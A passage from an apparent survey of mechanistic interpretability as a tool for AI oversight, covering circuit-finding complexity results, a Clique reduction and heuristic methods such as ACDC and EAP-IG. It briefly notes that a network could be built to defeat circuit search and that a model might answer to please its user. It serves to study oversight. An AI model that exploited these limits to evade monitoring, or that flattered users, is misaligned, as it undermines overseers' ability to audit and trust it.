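In trained networks, the choice can be among far more explanations than {a} and {b}. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to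 five, the median number of such readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so the count includes larger ones that contain smaller ones, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest still left more than one explanation. They worked with very small networks and leave open whether large language models behave in the same way.

One pragmatic response they discuss is that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable as long as each supports prediction or control. This seems right for prediction, since an overseer can forecast the output equally well from {a} or {b}. It holds for control only if someone has tested the explanation under the intervention she plans. From either circuit, she would wrongly conclude that ablating a single neuron would switch the output off.

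### Matching the tasks to the roles

Monitoring and vouching depend mainly on prediction, while changing and auditing make their heaviest demands on other roles.

| Task | Main role | Reason | In the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Prediction | An alarm has to go off at the right time, with or without a reason | Read a |
| Changing | Control | The edit has to work in the whole model and leave other behaviour intact | Ablate both a and b to keep the output off |
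| Auditing | Description, then explanation | The auditor does not yet know what to predict, and after noticing something odd has to learn when it matters | Record both neurons, then test which combinations turn the output on |
| Vouching | Prediction for every case the claim covers | A single exception makes the claim false | Check both inputs, or prove what the output does on each |

A task that mainly needs one of these may also need others. The person who responds to an alarm may want to know why it went off. An engineer who edits a model has to predict the side effects, though she can often measure them instead of deriving them from a mechanism. An auditor may not need an explanation if a description suggests a test prompt that produces the harmful output, but she does need one to find out why a model gave an answer, for instance whether it gave a correct answer because the answer was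 correct or because it predicted that the user would like it.

Vouching for a model requires unusually broad predictions. In the two-neuron network, two runs cover every input, so no explanation is necessary. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so a general argument has to replace the missing runs, and that argument could come from an explanation. It must also hold for the model after any repair. In the two-neuron network, for example, someone who ablates a cannot promise that the output will stay off without also accounting for b.

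The dependence claim rests on the premise that an overseer must know the mechanism behind a behaviour. This premise is thus most plausible for tasks that require explanation and least plausible for monitoring. Whether it holds for changing a model is an open question in each case, because people can find an intervention that works without understanding why. Even where an explanation is necessary, a sufficient circuit may not provide it, as {a} shows.

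### Does prediction fail where explanation would hold?

Someone could object that monitoring needs explanation as well as prediction, because a prediction without an explanation relies on a pattern that held in the past. If a new kind of input breaks the pattern, the prediction fails without warning, and overseers worry most about new inputs.

The two-neuron network can be extended to give an example of this. Suppose it has a second input, which was 0 in every test. Neuron a still copies only the original input, but b turns on if either input is 1. When the new input is 1 and the original is 0, a is 0, b is 1 and the output is 1. A monitor that reads only a wrongly predicts an output of 0. An overseer who knew that either neuron can turn the output on would have read both.

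But a circuit found on the same tests can fail in the same way. The circuit {a} reproduced every tested output but gives 0 on the new input, as the monitor does. The circuit {b} would have given the right answer, but the tests gave no reason to choose it over {a}. Even an explanation that includes both neurons would fail if a third neuron, inactive in every test, also led to the output. To rule that out, the overseer has to know that no other route to the output exists anywhere in the network.

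Researchers have met this problem in practice. They call it an interpretability illusion when a simplified account matches the model on a test set but not on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues trace such illusions partly to the difference between local and global queries. Current methods can find circuits that are faithful on given inputs, but they are unlikely to find circuits that are faithful on all inputs, which is harder.

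The objection still has some force, because an explanation can show where a prediction might go wrong. An overseer who knows that either neuron is enough can infer that she should look for inputs that activate b but not a. She could not infer this from a reading of a. But she benefits only if she carries out the search, and she can test a probe in a similar way, on inputs chosen to be unlike its training examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this kind of deliberate search for contrary evidence in their account of fruitfulness. Without it, a circuit gives her no better grounds for confidence on new inputs than an untested probe does.

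## How hard it is to find circuits: the complexity results

A huge number of candidate circuits does not by itself make a search hard. An engineer who wants to connect 100 towns with as little cable as possible has 10¹⁹⁶ layouts to choose from, but can find the best one quickly by repeatedly adding the shortest cable between two towns that have no route between them yet. To show that a circuit query has no such fast method, theorists prove that one would also give fast methods for problems where decades of work have found none.

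Adolfi and colleagues (2025) analysed the computational complexity of many circuit queries on MLPs. Barceló and colleagues (2020) had earlier compared how hard it is to explain the decisions of MLPs and of simpler models, but they asked which parts of the input determine the output, not which parts of the network do. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that it is hard to find, even approximately, a circuit that suffices for a behaviour, even if a researcher has a complete map of the network and can observe and disturb every part of it. These proofs did not carry over to artificial networks because they concerned abstract graphs that stood for biological networks.

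Proofs of this kind are about the problem itself, so they hold for any method of solving it. Adolfi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the proofs therefore apply to people, software and any combination of the two. The same limits apply to an overseer who hands the search to a capable AI system, as long as she wants a fast procedure that is right on every network.

### The problem and its variants

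Written for a whole layer at a time, the calculation of an MLP M starts from the input, h₀ = x, and each later layer is

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ contains the weights leading into layer i, bᵢ contains that layer's constants, and fᵢ turns negative sums into zero. The last layer works differently: each of its neurons outputs 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A circuit C keeps all the connections among its neurons, and |C| is the number of those neurons. It has to include all the network's input and output neurons. C(x) is the circuit's output on x when the other neurons are gone.

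Adolfi and colleagues define the bounded local sufficient circuit problem as follows.

- Given: an MLP M, an input x, and a whole number u that is no larger than |M|.
- Return: a circuit C in M with |C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x), or the answer that none exists.

The global version leaves out x and requires C(x) = M(x) for every possible input.

One can also drop the size bound u or ask for the smallest circuit. Without a bound, the plain query is trivial because the whole network always qualifies. Requiring the circuit to be minimal makes the query nontrivial again, but a minimal circuit is not necessarily the smallest. For example, the toy network of Hadad and colleagues had minimal circuits of one and of two components.

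The quasi-minimal version requires only a sufficient circuit C and a single breaking point, a neuron v in C whose removal changes the circuit's output.

Each query also has a yes-or-no form, such as "is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons?" Anyone who could find the circuit could also answer that question, so the search is at least as hard as the yes-or-no form.

### The results

The results use several complexity classes besides NP.

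- A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP, so that a proposed solution is quick to check.
- coNP is the mirror image of NP. Its problems have short proofs for the answer "no". To show that a behaviour is not robust, for instance, it is enough to name one small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, whereas a "yes" may require going through all such sets.
- Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") contains questions of the form "is there a C such that, for every x, something easy to check is true?" Π₂ᵖ contains those that begin with "for every" and continue with "there is".
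- #P contains the problems of counting solutions, and its hardest members are at least as hard as everything in the classes above.

The table gives the classification of each query. "Open" marks the cases that Adolfi and colleagues leave unsettled.

| Query | What it asks | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit, bounded | At most u neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
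| Minimal sufficient circuit, bounded | The same, with no sufficient proper subset | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, unbounded | A minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, unbounded | A sufficient circuit and one breaking point | Polynomial | Open |
| Number of sufficient circuits | A count | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Ablation, bounded | At most u neurons whose removal changes the network's output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
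| Clamping, bounded | At most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching, bounded | At most k neurons that carry one input's output over to others | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Quasi-minimal patching, unbounded | A set that does this, and one breaking point | Polynomial | Open |
| Necessary circuit, bounded | At most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
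| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Gnostic neurons | At least k neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial | Open |

An entry such as "NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ" means that the query is at least as hard as any problem in NP and no harder than the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has shown where between these bounds it lies.

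Gnostic neurons are easy to find because each neuron can be tested separately. Given 500 inputs that contain a concept and 500 that do not, the researcher runs the network 1,000 times, records all activations, and keeps the neurons that are on the correct side of the threshold for every input. Finding them is still tractable if they must also affect the output.

The hard queries are hard only because there are so many combinations of components to consider. Necessary circuits are an extreme case, since even checking a proposed one on a single input may require comparing it with every sufficient circuit in the network.

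The unbounded minimal circuit case remains open. Removing neurons one at a time until no more can be removed does not always find a minimal circuit, because two neurons may cancel each other out. Removing either one can then change the output, while removing both leaves it intact. Even when no single neuron can be removed, the circuit may therefore still contain a smaller sufficient circuit.

### A puzzle about friends, turned into a network

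Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that the bounded query is NP-hard, and they use the same construction in the 2025 paper. They start from a well-known NP-hard problem called Clique, which is to decide whether a group contains k people who are all friends with one another, given a list of who is friends with whom. They then translate any instance of Clique into a network that has a small sufficient circuit exactly when the group contains k such people.

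For example, suppose five people, A to E, have the friendships AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, and k is 3. The network has one neuron for each person and one for each friendship, plus one input and one output neuron.

| Layer | Neurons | Constant | Output when the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People | A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 1 each |
| Friendships | AB, AC, BC, CD, DE | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 each |
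| Output | 1 | −2 | 5 − 2 = 3, which is positive, so 1 |

The input neuron connects to every person neuron, each person neuron connects to the neurons for that person's friendships, and every friendship neuron connects to the output neuron. All these connections have weight 1. A friendship neuron is active only if both friends are present, because with only one of them the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. The output neuron has a constant set so that it activates only if at least three friendship neurons are active, since there are three pairs among three people.

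The circuit query now asks for a sufficient circuit of at most 8 neurons: three people, three friendships, the input and the output.

1. Suppose three people are all friends. Here they are A, B and C. Keep their neurons, the neurons for AB, AC and BC, and the input and output. The output sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the circuit outputs 1, as the whole network does, and it has exactly 8 neurons.
2. Suppose, conversely, that someone finds a sufficient circuit of at most 8 neurons. It contains the input and the output, which leaves at most 6 others. At least three friendship neurons must be active, so at most three people remain. Three people form only three pairs, so all three pairs must be friends.

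If B and C stop being friends, the group no longer contains three mutual friends. The network still outputs 1, since 4 − 2 = 2. But any three of the remaining friendships involve at least four people, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 9 neurons, and the answer to the query changes to "none exists".

For a general k, the output neuron's constant is −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1) and the bound is u = k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2. (If the group has fewer than k(k − 1)/2 friendships, it cannot contain k mutual friends, and no network is needed.) A computer can write down the network quickly, because the network has only one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and two others. An efficient algorithm for the circuit query would therefore give an efficient algorithm for Clique, and so for every problem in NP.

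The network has a single input neuron, whose value is 0 or 1. On 0, both the network and the eight-neuron circuit output 0. The circuit therefore agrees with the network on every input, and the same construction proves that the global query is NP-hard too.

The proof for ablation adds neurons that suppress each person, so the output starts at 0. The output switches to 1 only after someone removes the suppressing neurons of k mutual friends. An overseer looking for a small set of neurons that keeps a behaviour switched off would have to solve the same kind of problem.

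### When the circuit has to work on every input

NP-hardness understates how hard the global query is. Written out, it asks whether

∃ C ⊆ M with |C| ≤ u, such that ∀ x: C(x) = M(x).

A machine that could instantly answer any question in NP would settle the local query directly. For the global query, it could check a proposed circuit C, because whether C and M differ on some input is a question in NP. But someone would still have to find the right circuit to check.

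Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global query is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ by starting from a problem about statements that are always true. For example, "It is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Monday and raining" is always true, even without its last part. Deciding whether k parts of such a statement are enough to keep it always true is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. They build an MLP with a pair of neurons for each part. Every circuit that is sufficient on all inputs must keep the neurons for the basic facts, such as whether it is raining, and may drop only those for unnecessary parts, so finding a small circuit amounts to finding a short statement that is still always true.

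*Less Is Harder Than More*, a preprint by Simas (2026), gives an example of how much local and global answers can differ, though it involves removing inputs rather than neurons. A small classifier of handwritten digits receives each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 distinct images not used in training, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images, the classifier needed 15, so someone who relied on the 510 images would have discarded four blocks that sometimes matter.

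Simas could establish this without running through all 4.3 billion images because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the images into groups that each receive one prediction. An auditor can read these groups from the tree and check whether two with different predictions contain images that look the same once a block is removed. An arbitrary compact circuit of logical operations doesn't expose its structure in this way, and checking even one such removal for it is coNP-complete.

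### Satisfiability solvers

The difference between NP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete matters for practical work because every NP-complete problem can be translated efficiently into satisfiability, or SAT. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a statement made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some assignment of values. SAT is itself NP-complete, but researchers have worked for decades on programs that solve it. Adolfi and colleagues say that these techniques work reasonably well in practice, and suggest using them for the local queries on sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping and patching.

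For the network of friends, the translation would have one variable for each of the ten neurons that a circuit may keep or drop, and further variables for the activations. The statement would require that every activation follows from the ones before it, that at most 8 neurons stay, and that the output is 1. Any assignment that makes the statement true describes a sufficient circuit. If the solver proves that no such assignment exists, then no sufficient circuit of at most 8 neurons exists. A heuristic search could not prove this by failing to find one.

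Adolfi and colleagues don't try this on a network. "Efficient" means only that the size of the statement grows polynomially with the size of the network. A model with 100 million weights performs at least 100 million multiplications for one input, and the statement has to describe each of them digit by digit. It could be too large for any solver to even start the search.

SAT is NP-hard, but SAT solvers succeed on many instances that people want to solve because those instances have structure that the worst ones lack. NP-hardness therefore doesn't make a problem hopeless in practice. Whether problems about trained networks also have such structure is an empirical question.

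The global query cannot be translated efficiently into SAT unless Σ₂ᵖ and NP are the same class, which theorists consider unlikely. One could still use a SAT solver repeatedly, first to find a circuit that agrees with the model on a few inputs, then to find an input on which the two differ, and then start again with that input added to the list. Each round is a problem in NP, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially.

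### Shallow networks and small circuits

A natural hope is that the difficulty comes from very deep networks, or from large and tangled circuits. If so, it would disappear for a shallow network or a behaviour with a small circuit. Parameterized complexity is the branch of the theory that examines such hopes. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most

f(k) · nᶜ

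steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and k is a feature of the problem, such as the number of layers. The function f may grow as fast as it likes. The algorithm can then be exponentially slow in k and still be practical as long as k stays small.

For example, take n = 1,000 and k = 10. An algorithm that needs 2ᵏ · n steps takes about a million steps. One that tries every group of 10 has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups to try. Both running times are polynomial in n if k is fixed, but in the second the exponent grows with k. Theorists believe this growth is unavoidable for W[1]-hard problems, such as finding k people who are all friends with each other. W[1]-hardness plays the same role here as NP-hardness does for ordinary polynomial time.

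The network of friends shows why circuits aren't easier to find in shallow networks. However large the group is, the network has two hidden layers, one input neuron, one output neuron, and no weight larger than 1. Its constants and the size of the requested circuit depend only on k. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a bounded sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when all of these, along with the circuit's own depth and width, are small at once.

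The result about circuit size matters most for interpretability. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that a model carries out each of its capabilities with a small subnetwork. Even if this is true of every behaviour an overseer cares about, the subnetworks are not easy to find in general. Trying every set of neurons is possible when the sets are very small. A network with a million neurons has a million single neurons to ablate and about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and each further neuron in the set adds several orders of magnitude to the number of sets.

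Limiting the total number of neurons makes the queries fixed-parameter tractable, as does limiting both the number of layers and their width. This helps only with small networks, where trying every subset of neurons is feasible.

Robustness has a more useful parameter, the number of neurons the overseer suspects. Suppose she suspects a set H of 20 neurons and wants to know whether the output on an input depends on any combination of them. She can test all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets with one run of the network each, regardless of how many neurons lie outside H. With 40 neurons in H, she would need about 1.1 × 10¹² runs. Checking every possible input this way is practical only if the network also has few input neurons. The query is therefore practical for an overseer who already suspects a small set of neurons, but it doesn't help her find those neurons.

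It is unknown whether other features of a network would make sufficient circuits tractable to find. Adolfi and colleagues want experimenters to propose features that are small in real networks, and they want theorists to test whether an algorithm can exploit them.

### Approximate answers

An overseer seldom needs the smallest circuit and could often use a slightly larger one if she could find it quickly. Adolfi and colleagues examine five kinds of approximation and find that none is possible for bounded sufficient circuits. The same is true of ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits.

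One kind of approximation algorithm would return a circuit with at most d neurons more than the minimum, for some fixed d. The 2024 paper argues that this is no easier than finding a smallest circuit. Suppose d is 9, and a large network consists of ten copies of a hard one, joined so that a sufficient circuit for the large network must contain a sufficient circuit for each copy. The algorithm's circuit for the large network would have at most 9 unnecessary neurons, so at least one copy would have none, and the part of the circuit in that copy would be a smallest circuit for the original network.

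Another kind of approximation allows an error in proportion to the size of the smallest circuit. The user chooses a tolerance, say 10% or 1%, and a smaller tolerance takes longer to compute. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists for sufficient circuits unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP is tractable. Their proof doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that always stays within some fixed factor of the minimum, such as twice its size. That could be good enough in practice, since a researcher who wants a place to start experimenting might accept 200 neurons instead of 100. For necessary circuits, no fixed factor is possible either.

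The remaining three kinds involve chance or rare failures:

- an algorithm that is always fast, and correct in all but a small number of cases;
- an algorithm that is always fast, and correct with high probability on each case;
- an algorithm that is always correct, and fast with high probability.

Adolfi and colleagues rule out all three, assuming conjectures that most theorists accept. Here "a small number" means an absolute count rather than a proportion. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so an algorithm could fail on an enormous number of networks and still succeed on 99.9% of them. Nobody knows how to prove from NP-hardness alone that no such algorithm exists.

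### Twenty tests for a million neurons

The quasi-minimal query avoids these barriers. A short algorithm solves it using binary search, which halves the remaining search range at each step.

1. Put the neurons that may be removed in some order.
2. Note that with none of them removed the output is right, and that with all of them removed it is not.
3. Remove the first half and run what is left on the input x. If the output is still right, the switch from right to wrong lies later in the order; otherwise a switch lies earlier.
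4. Repeat with the half that contains the switch, until only one neuron separates a circuit that works from one that does not.
5. Return the circuit that works, with that neuron as the breaking point.

Each test halves the range, so 20 tests narrow 1,048,576 (2²⁰) candidate neurons to one. The output may switch between right and wrong several times along the order, but the algorithm still works because it needs to find only one switch, and the outputs at the two ends of the range always differ.

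The search guarantees only that the circuit has a breaking point. The circuit's size depends entirely on the order in which the search tries removing neurons. In the network of five friends, ten neurons may be removed. If the order begins with E, DE, D and CD, the output stays the same after all four are removed, because AB, AC and BC remain active. If A comes next, removing it leaves only one active friendship, and the output changes. The search then returns the eight-neuron circuit, the smallest possible, with A as its breaking point.

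Suppose the order begins with A, then B. Removing A leaves the friendships BC, CD and DE active, so the output doesn't change. Removing B as well leaves only two active, and the output changes. The search returns 11 of the network's 12 neurons, with B as the breaking point. Two of the 11, AB and AC, no longer do anything. This answer is as correct as the other one. In the worst case, the first neuron in the order is the breaking point and the "circuit" is the whole network.

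A good order would solve the hard problem, so we can't expect to find one quickly for every network. Adolfi and colleagues propose using weights and gradients to estimate how much each neuron matters, then choosing the order accordingly. This may produce much smaller circuits in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to. A similar algorithm handles quasi-minimal patching. Adolfi and colleagues also think that popular discovery methods, which remove components as long as the behaviour hardly changes, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones.

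### What the theorems leave out

All the hardness results describe the worst case. A fast algorithm might fail only on networks like the network of friends, which nobody trained to do anything. The results also describe how the effort grows with the size of the network, so they can't be used to calculate the effort for a particular model. An overseer with one model to examine may have an easy case. She has less reason to expect one if the model's maker wanted to defeat the search, because the proofs also show how to hide a difficult puzzle in a network.

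The theorems are about MLPs. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to bear on searches for circuits of single neurons in large language models. Many researchers instead search for circuits of attention heads or sparse autoencoder features, which the proofs don't directly cover. Using coarser parts reduces the number of candidate circuits, but even GPT-2 small still has too many to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that treating a whole MLP block as one unit simplifies the search. They prefer neurons because they think neurons better reflect what the network computes, but this is debatable when single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

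A sufficient circuit runs with all other neurons set to zero. This value is arbitrary, but the hardness does not depend on it. The patching query uses activations from real inputs instead and is still NP-complete for a given set of inputs.

Most of the proofs also require the circuit to have exactly the same output as the network. Since the outputs are only 0 or 1, the circuit only has to reach the same decision, and its internal sums may be quite different. Researchers usually work with graded outputs, though, and accept a circuit that recovers most of a difference between two scores. Adolfi and colleagues list such approximate outputs as a subject for further work. Moving from whole numbers to continuous ones sometimes makes a problem easy. For example, choosing the best mix of quantities under linear constraints is tractable if fractions are allowed, but NP-hard if every quantity must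 be 0 or 1. For other problems the change makes no difference, and nobody has shown in general whether graded outputs make circuit queries easy.

### Are trained networks easy cases?

Adolfi and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the worst case may never occur. First, they argue that researchers know little about the structure of trained networks, so it makes sense to start by asking which problems one can solve without assuming any structure. Second, they think experiments suggest that worst-case analysis captures "a lower bound on real-world complexity".

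The theorems, taken literally, cannot provide such a bound, because finding circuits can be hard for a class of networks as a whole but easy for every trained network in it. The reply therefore depends on the experiments. Adolfi and colleagues cite studies of interpretability illusions, of circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary, and of results that varied widely with the task and the method's settings.

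These are failures of particular heuristics, and a heuristic can fail on an easy problem. The binary search that began with A and B returned 11 neurons because its search order was bad, even though anyone can see the three friends in that network at a glance. A method may also find no small, faithful circuit because the model doesn't contain one, in which case an exact algorithm wouldn't find one either, however easy the search was.

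Adolfi and colleagues describe an optimistic scenario in which trained networks have enough helpful structure for general-purpose heuristics to work well on them, and say the evidence so far is against it. Repeated failures of such heuristics in experiments count against this scenario, so an overseer should not assume that a circuit found by a current method is the smallest one or that it holds on new inputs. But the failures don't show that a better algorithm for trained networks is impossible.

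Redundancy is one kind of structure that could make the search easier, because a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit for a behaviour if the network contains many of them. The tiny trained network in which Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits is an example. But each of those circuits is a competing explanation, so the overseer has more explanations to choose between. Measuring a network's redundancy is also hard, since counting the sufficient circuits exactly is #P-complete even for one input. Random sampling gives only a rough estimate. If one in a hundred subsets of a given size were sufficient, a few hundred random samples would very probably include one. But if none of the samples is sufficient, there may still be many sufficient circuits of that size.

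Researchers could get more direct evidence by solving the same query exactly on trained networks of increasing size, for instance with a SAT solver, and recording how the time grows. Steep growth with every exact method would suggest that trained networks are hard cases. If the time grew slowly, trained networks would seem to have structure that the worst cases lack. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it would then be important to identify this structure in order to design an algorithm that uses it and comes with a guarantee.

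## Finding circuits with heuristics, and checking what they return

Researchers usually use a heuristic to search language models for circuits, then test the result. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the common workflow. The researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that elicit it and chooses a score for how strongly the model shows it. She then decides what counts as a component and removes parts of the network as long as the score stays high.

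Many current methods search over edges rather than neurons. An edge carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. Every component receives the output of all earlier ones through the residual stream, so even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Researchers remove an edge by patching it, which means giving the later component the output that the earlier one would have produced on a corrupted input, such as a sentence with one name swapped.

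With graded outputs, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Khadka measures it as

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token differ from the whole model's, and KL_cut is the same quantity with every edge cut. A perfect match gives f = 1, and a circuit no better than an empty one gives f = 0.

### Removing edges one at a time

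ACDC, a method from 2023, is a greedy search that decides on each edge once and never returns to it. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the search starts at the output and works backwards. It patches one edge, runs the model and measures the change in the score. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, the search removes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that lead into that edge's source component.

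Each test takes a run of the model. Khadka tried ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, such as completing "The capital of France is". He tried three thresholds for each behaviour and kept the smallest circuit that reached f = 0.9. The search took between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour. It returned circuits of 67 to 502 edges for nine behaviours, but for capitals no threshold gave an f above 0.72.

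The result also depends on the order of the tests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, which researchers tend to regard as deterministic, returned substantially different circuits when only the order of the heads within each layer varied.

### Scoring all edges at once

Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two runs per edge and example, according to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For 32,000 edges and 1,000 examples, that is 64 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead:

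effect of an edge ≈ slope × (clean activation − corrupted activation).

The slope is the rate at which the behaviour's score changes as the edge's activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives the slopes for all edges, so each example needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose the score is max(0, h − 1), where h is the activation on an edge, and h is 0 on the clean input and 3 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the score from 0 to 2. But the slope at h = 0 is zero, so EAP estimates that the edge has no effect. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. At h = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the slopes are 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 2/3, by the activation difference, 3, gives the correct effect, 2. The extra points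 require a few more passes per example.

The researcher then builds a circuit from the edges with the highest scores. In Khadka's comparison, about 100 edges were enough for three behaviours that depend on a few well-defined parts of the model, close to the number ACDC needed. Other behaviours took 700 edges or more. Two of the ten did not reach f = 0.9 with any number of top-scoring edges up to 3,000. Scoring the edges by a different measure still left two behaviours short of 0.9, though not the same two.

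### Graphs for a single prompt

ACDC and EAP-IG usually return one circuit for a whole set of prompts, made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, which people cannot read directly. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, show how readable features influence one another on a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe how to build these graphs.

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks. This is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the blocks will output. Each of its features can write to several later layers.
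2. Run the prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed.
3. Calculate the direct influence of each active feature on each later one. With attention fixed, this is the first feature's activation times the match between the direction it writes and the direction the second one reads, added up over the layers it writes to.
4. Prune or cluster the graph until a person can follow it.

Most of the extra computation goes into training a transcoder, which each model needs before its first graph can be drawn. The transcoder only approximates the MLP blocks, so a graph may cover only part of what the original model did. Attention patterns are also held fixed in the graph. If the model refused a request because one head attended to a particular word, the graph can show the effects of that attention but not why the head attended there.

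### Regression and a reusable search

A circuit of features may involve tens of thousands of them per layer, too many for interventions on each edge. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of many components on M inputs and then predicts each activation from earlier ones by linear regression. It chooses the weights A that minimise

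‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where X contains the recorded activations. The first term is the prediction error. The second charges for the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and the remaining ones are the circuit's edges. This problem is tractable because the weights can take fractional values.

For L locations in the network with d activations each, the cost is of the order of

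M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε),

where ε is the permitted distance from the best solution. Doubling the width d quadruples the cost, but the length of the prompts does not matter once the activations are on record. EAP-IG has to run the model forwards and backwards over every token, so CircuitLasso gains on long prompts. For prompts much shorter than d, Yin and colleagues put the break-even length at L(L − 1) / (24 · S · (2 + F) · √ε) tokens, where S is the number of transformer blocks and F the factor by which the MLPs widen. With L = 24, S = 12, F = 4 and ε = 0.0001, this comes to about 32 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

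On 17 small transformers with known circuits, the method's circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG. The method took 16.3 seconds, while EAP-IG took 49.1. But a regression can show that one activation predicts another without showing that it causes it. In GPT-2 small, the method linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues think this link is spurious and probably comes from sentences that contain both. An overseer who wants to change a model would have to test each edge by intervening on it.

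Khadka's own method, MechRL, addresses a different problem, which is that every search starts from scratch. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a policy, a program that removes edges in batches from the 3,000 that EAP-IG ranks highest. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls steeply if f drops below a target. After training on twelve variants of three tasks, the policy also produced circuits for seven new behaviours. For subject–verb agreement, for example, its circuit contained 11 of the 12 components that earlier researchers had found.

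The table compares the methods on the ten behaviours. The EAP-IG row uses scores based on the behaviour's own measure of success.

| Method | Runs of the model per behaviour | Behaviours that reached f = 0.9 | Edges in those circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3,401–19,940 | 9 of 10 | 67–502 |
| EAP-IG | A few per example | 8 of 10 | 100–2,000 |
| MechRL | About 2,500, plus 40,000 of extra training for each new behaviour | 8 of 10 | 290–1,123 |

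Training the policy took about 600,000 runs, so the policy saves nothing overall. It does weaken the premise that each behaviour requires a search from scratch, though only within one small model. Khadka left out one well-known behaviour, continuing repeated patterns, because a faithful circuit for it required around 16,000 candidate edges.

### New prompts

A circuit found by a search can depend on accidental features of the prompts used in that search, so the first check is to measure the circuit's faithfulness on other prompts. This test is easy to pass if the new prompts have the same form as the old ones. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives a reason to vary the form as well.

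Sun studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with more than 79,000 edges. The study measured how much each edge mattered for 64 kinds of sum, which differed in how many digits, from one to eight, each number had. The edge rankings for these kinds fell into about five groups, including one for sums with a longer first number and another for sums with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20% when the lengths of the two numbers were swapped. The groups shared important components, but a circuit for sums like 4,821 + 37 could still pass every test on such sums and be a poor account of how the model computes 37 + 4,821.

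This would be an interpretability illusion that appears on new inputs. Another kind can occur on the tested inputs, when patching creates activations that never arise in normal operation. Suppose the input is 0 or 1, neuron r copies it, neuron q is always 0, and the output is r + q. Neuron p also copies the input but isn't connected to the output.

A researcher now examines the direction that gives p and q equal weight. In normal operation, this direction doesn't carry information about the input to the output, because p has no influence on the output and q never changes. But when she patches it from a run on input 1 into a run on input 0, p and q both rise by 0.5 and the output rises from 0 to 0.5, so the direction seems to carry that information. If she ablates p and q to stop the behaviour, the output doesn't change, because r produces it.

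Critics raised this problem in 2023 against a method that searches for such directions, as Méloux and colleagues recount in their study of tiny networks. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That reply does not help an overseer who wants to know which parts to remove.

### Resampled and reworded prompts

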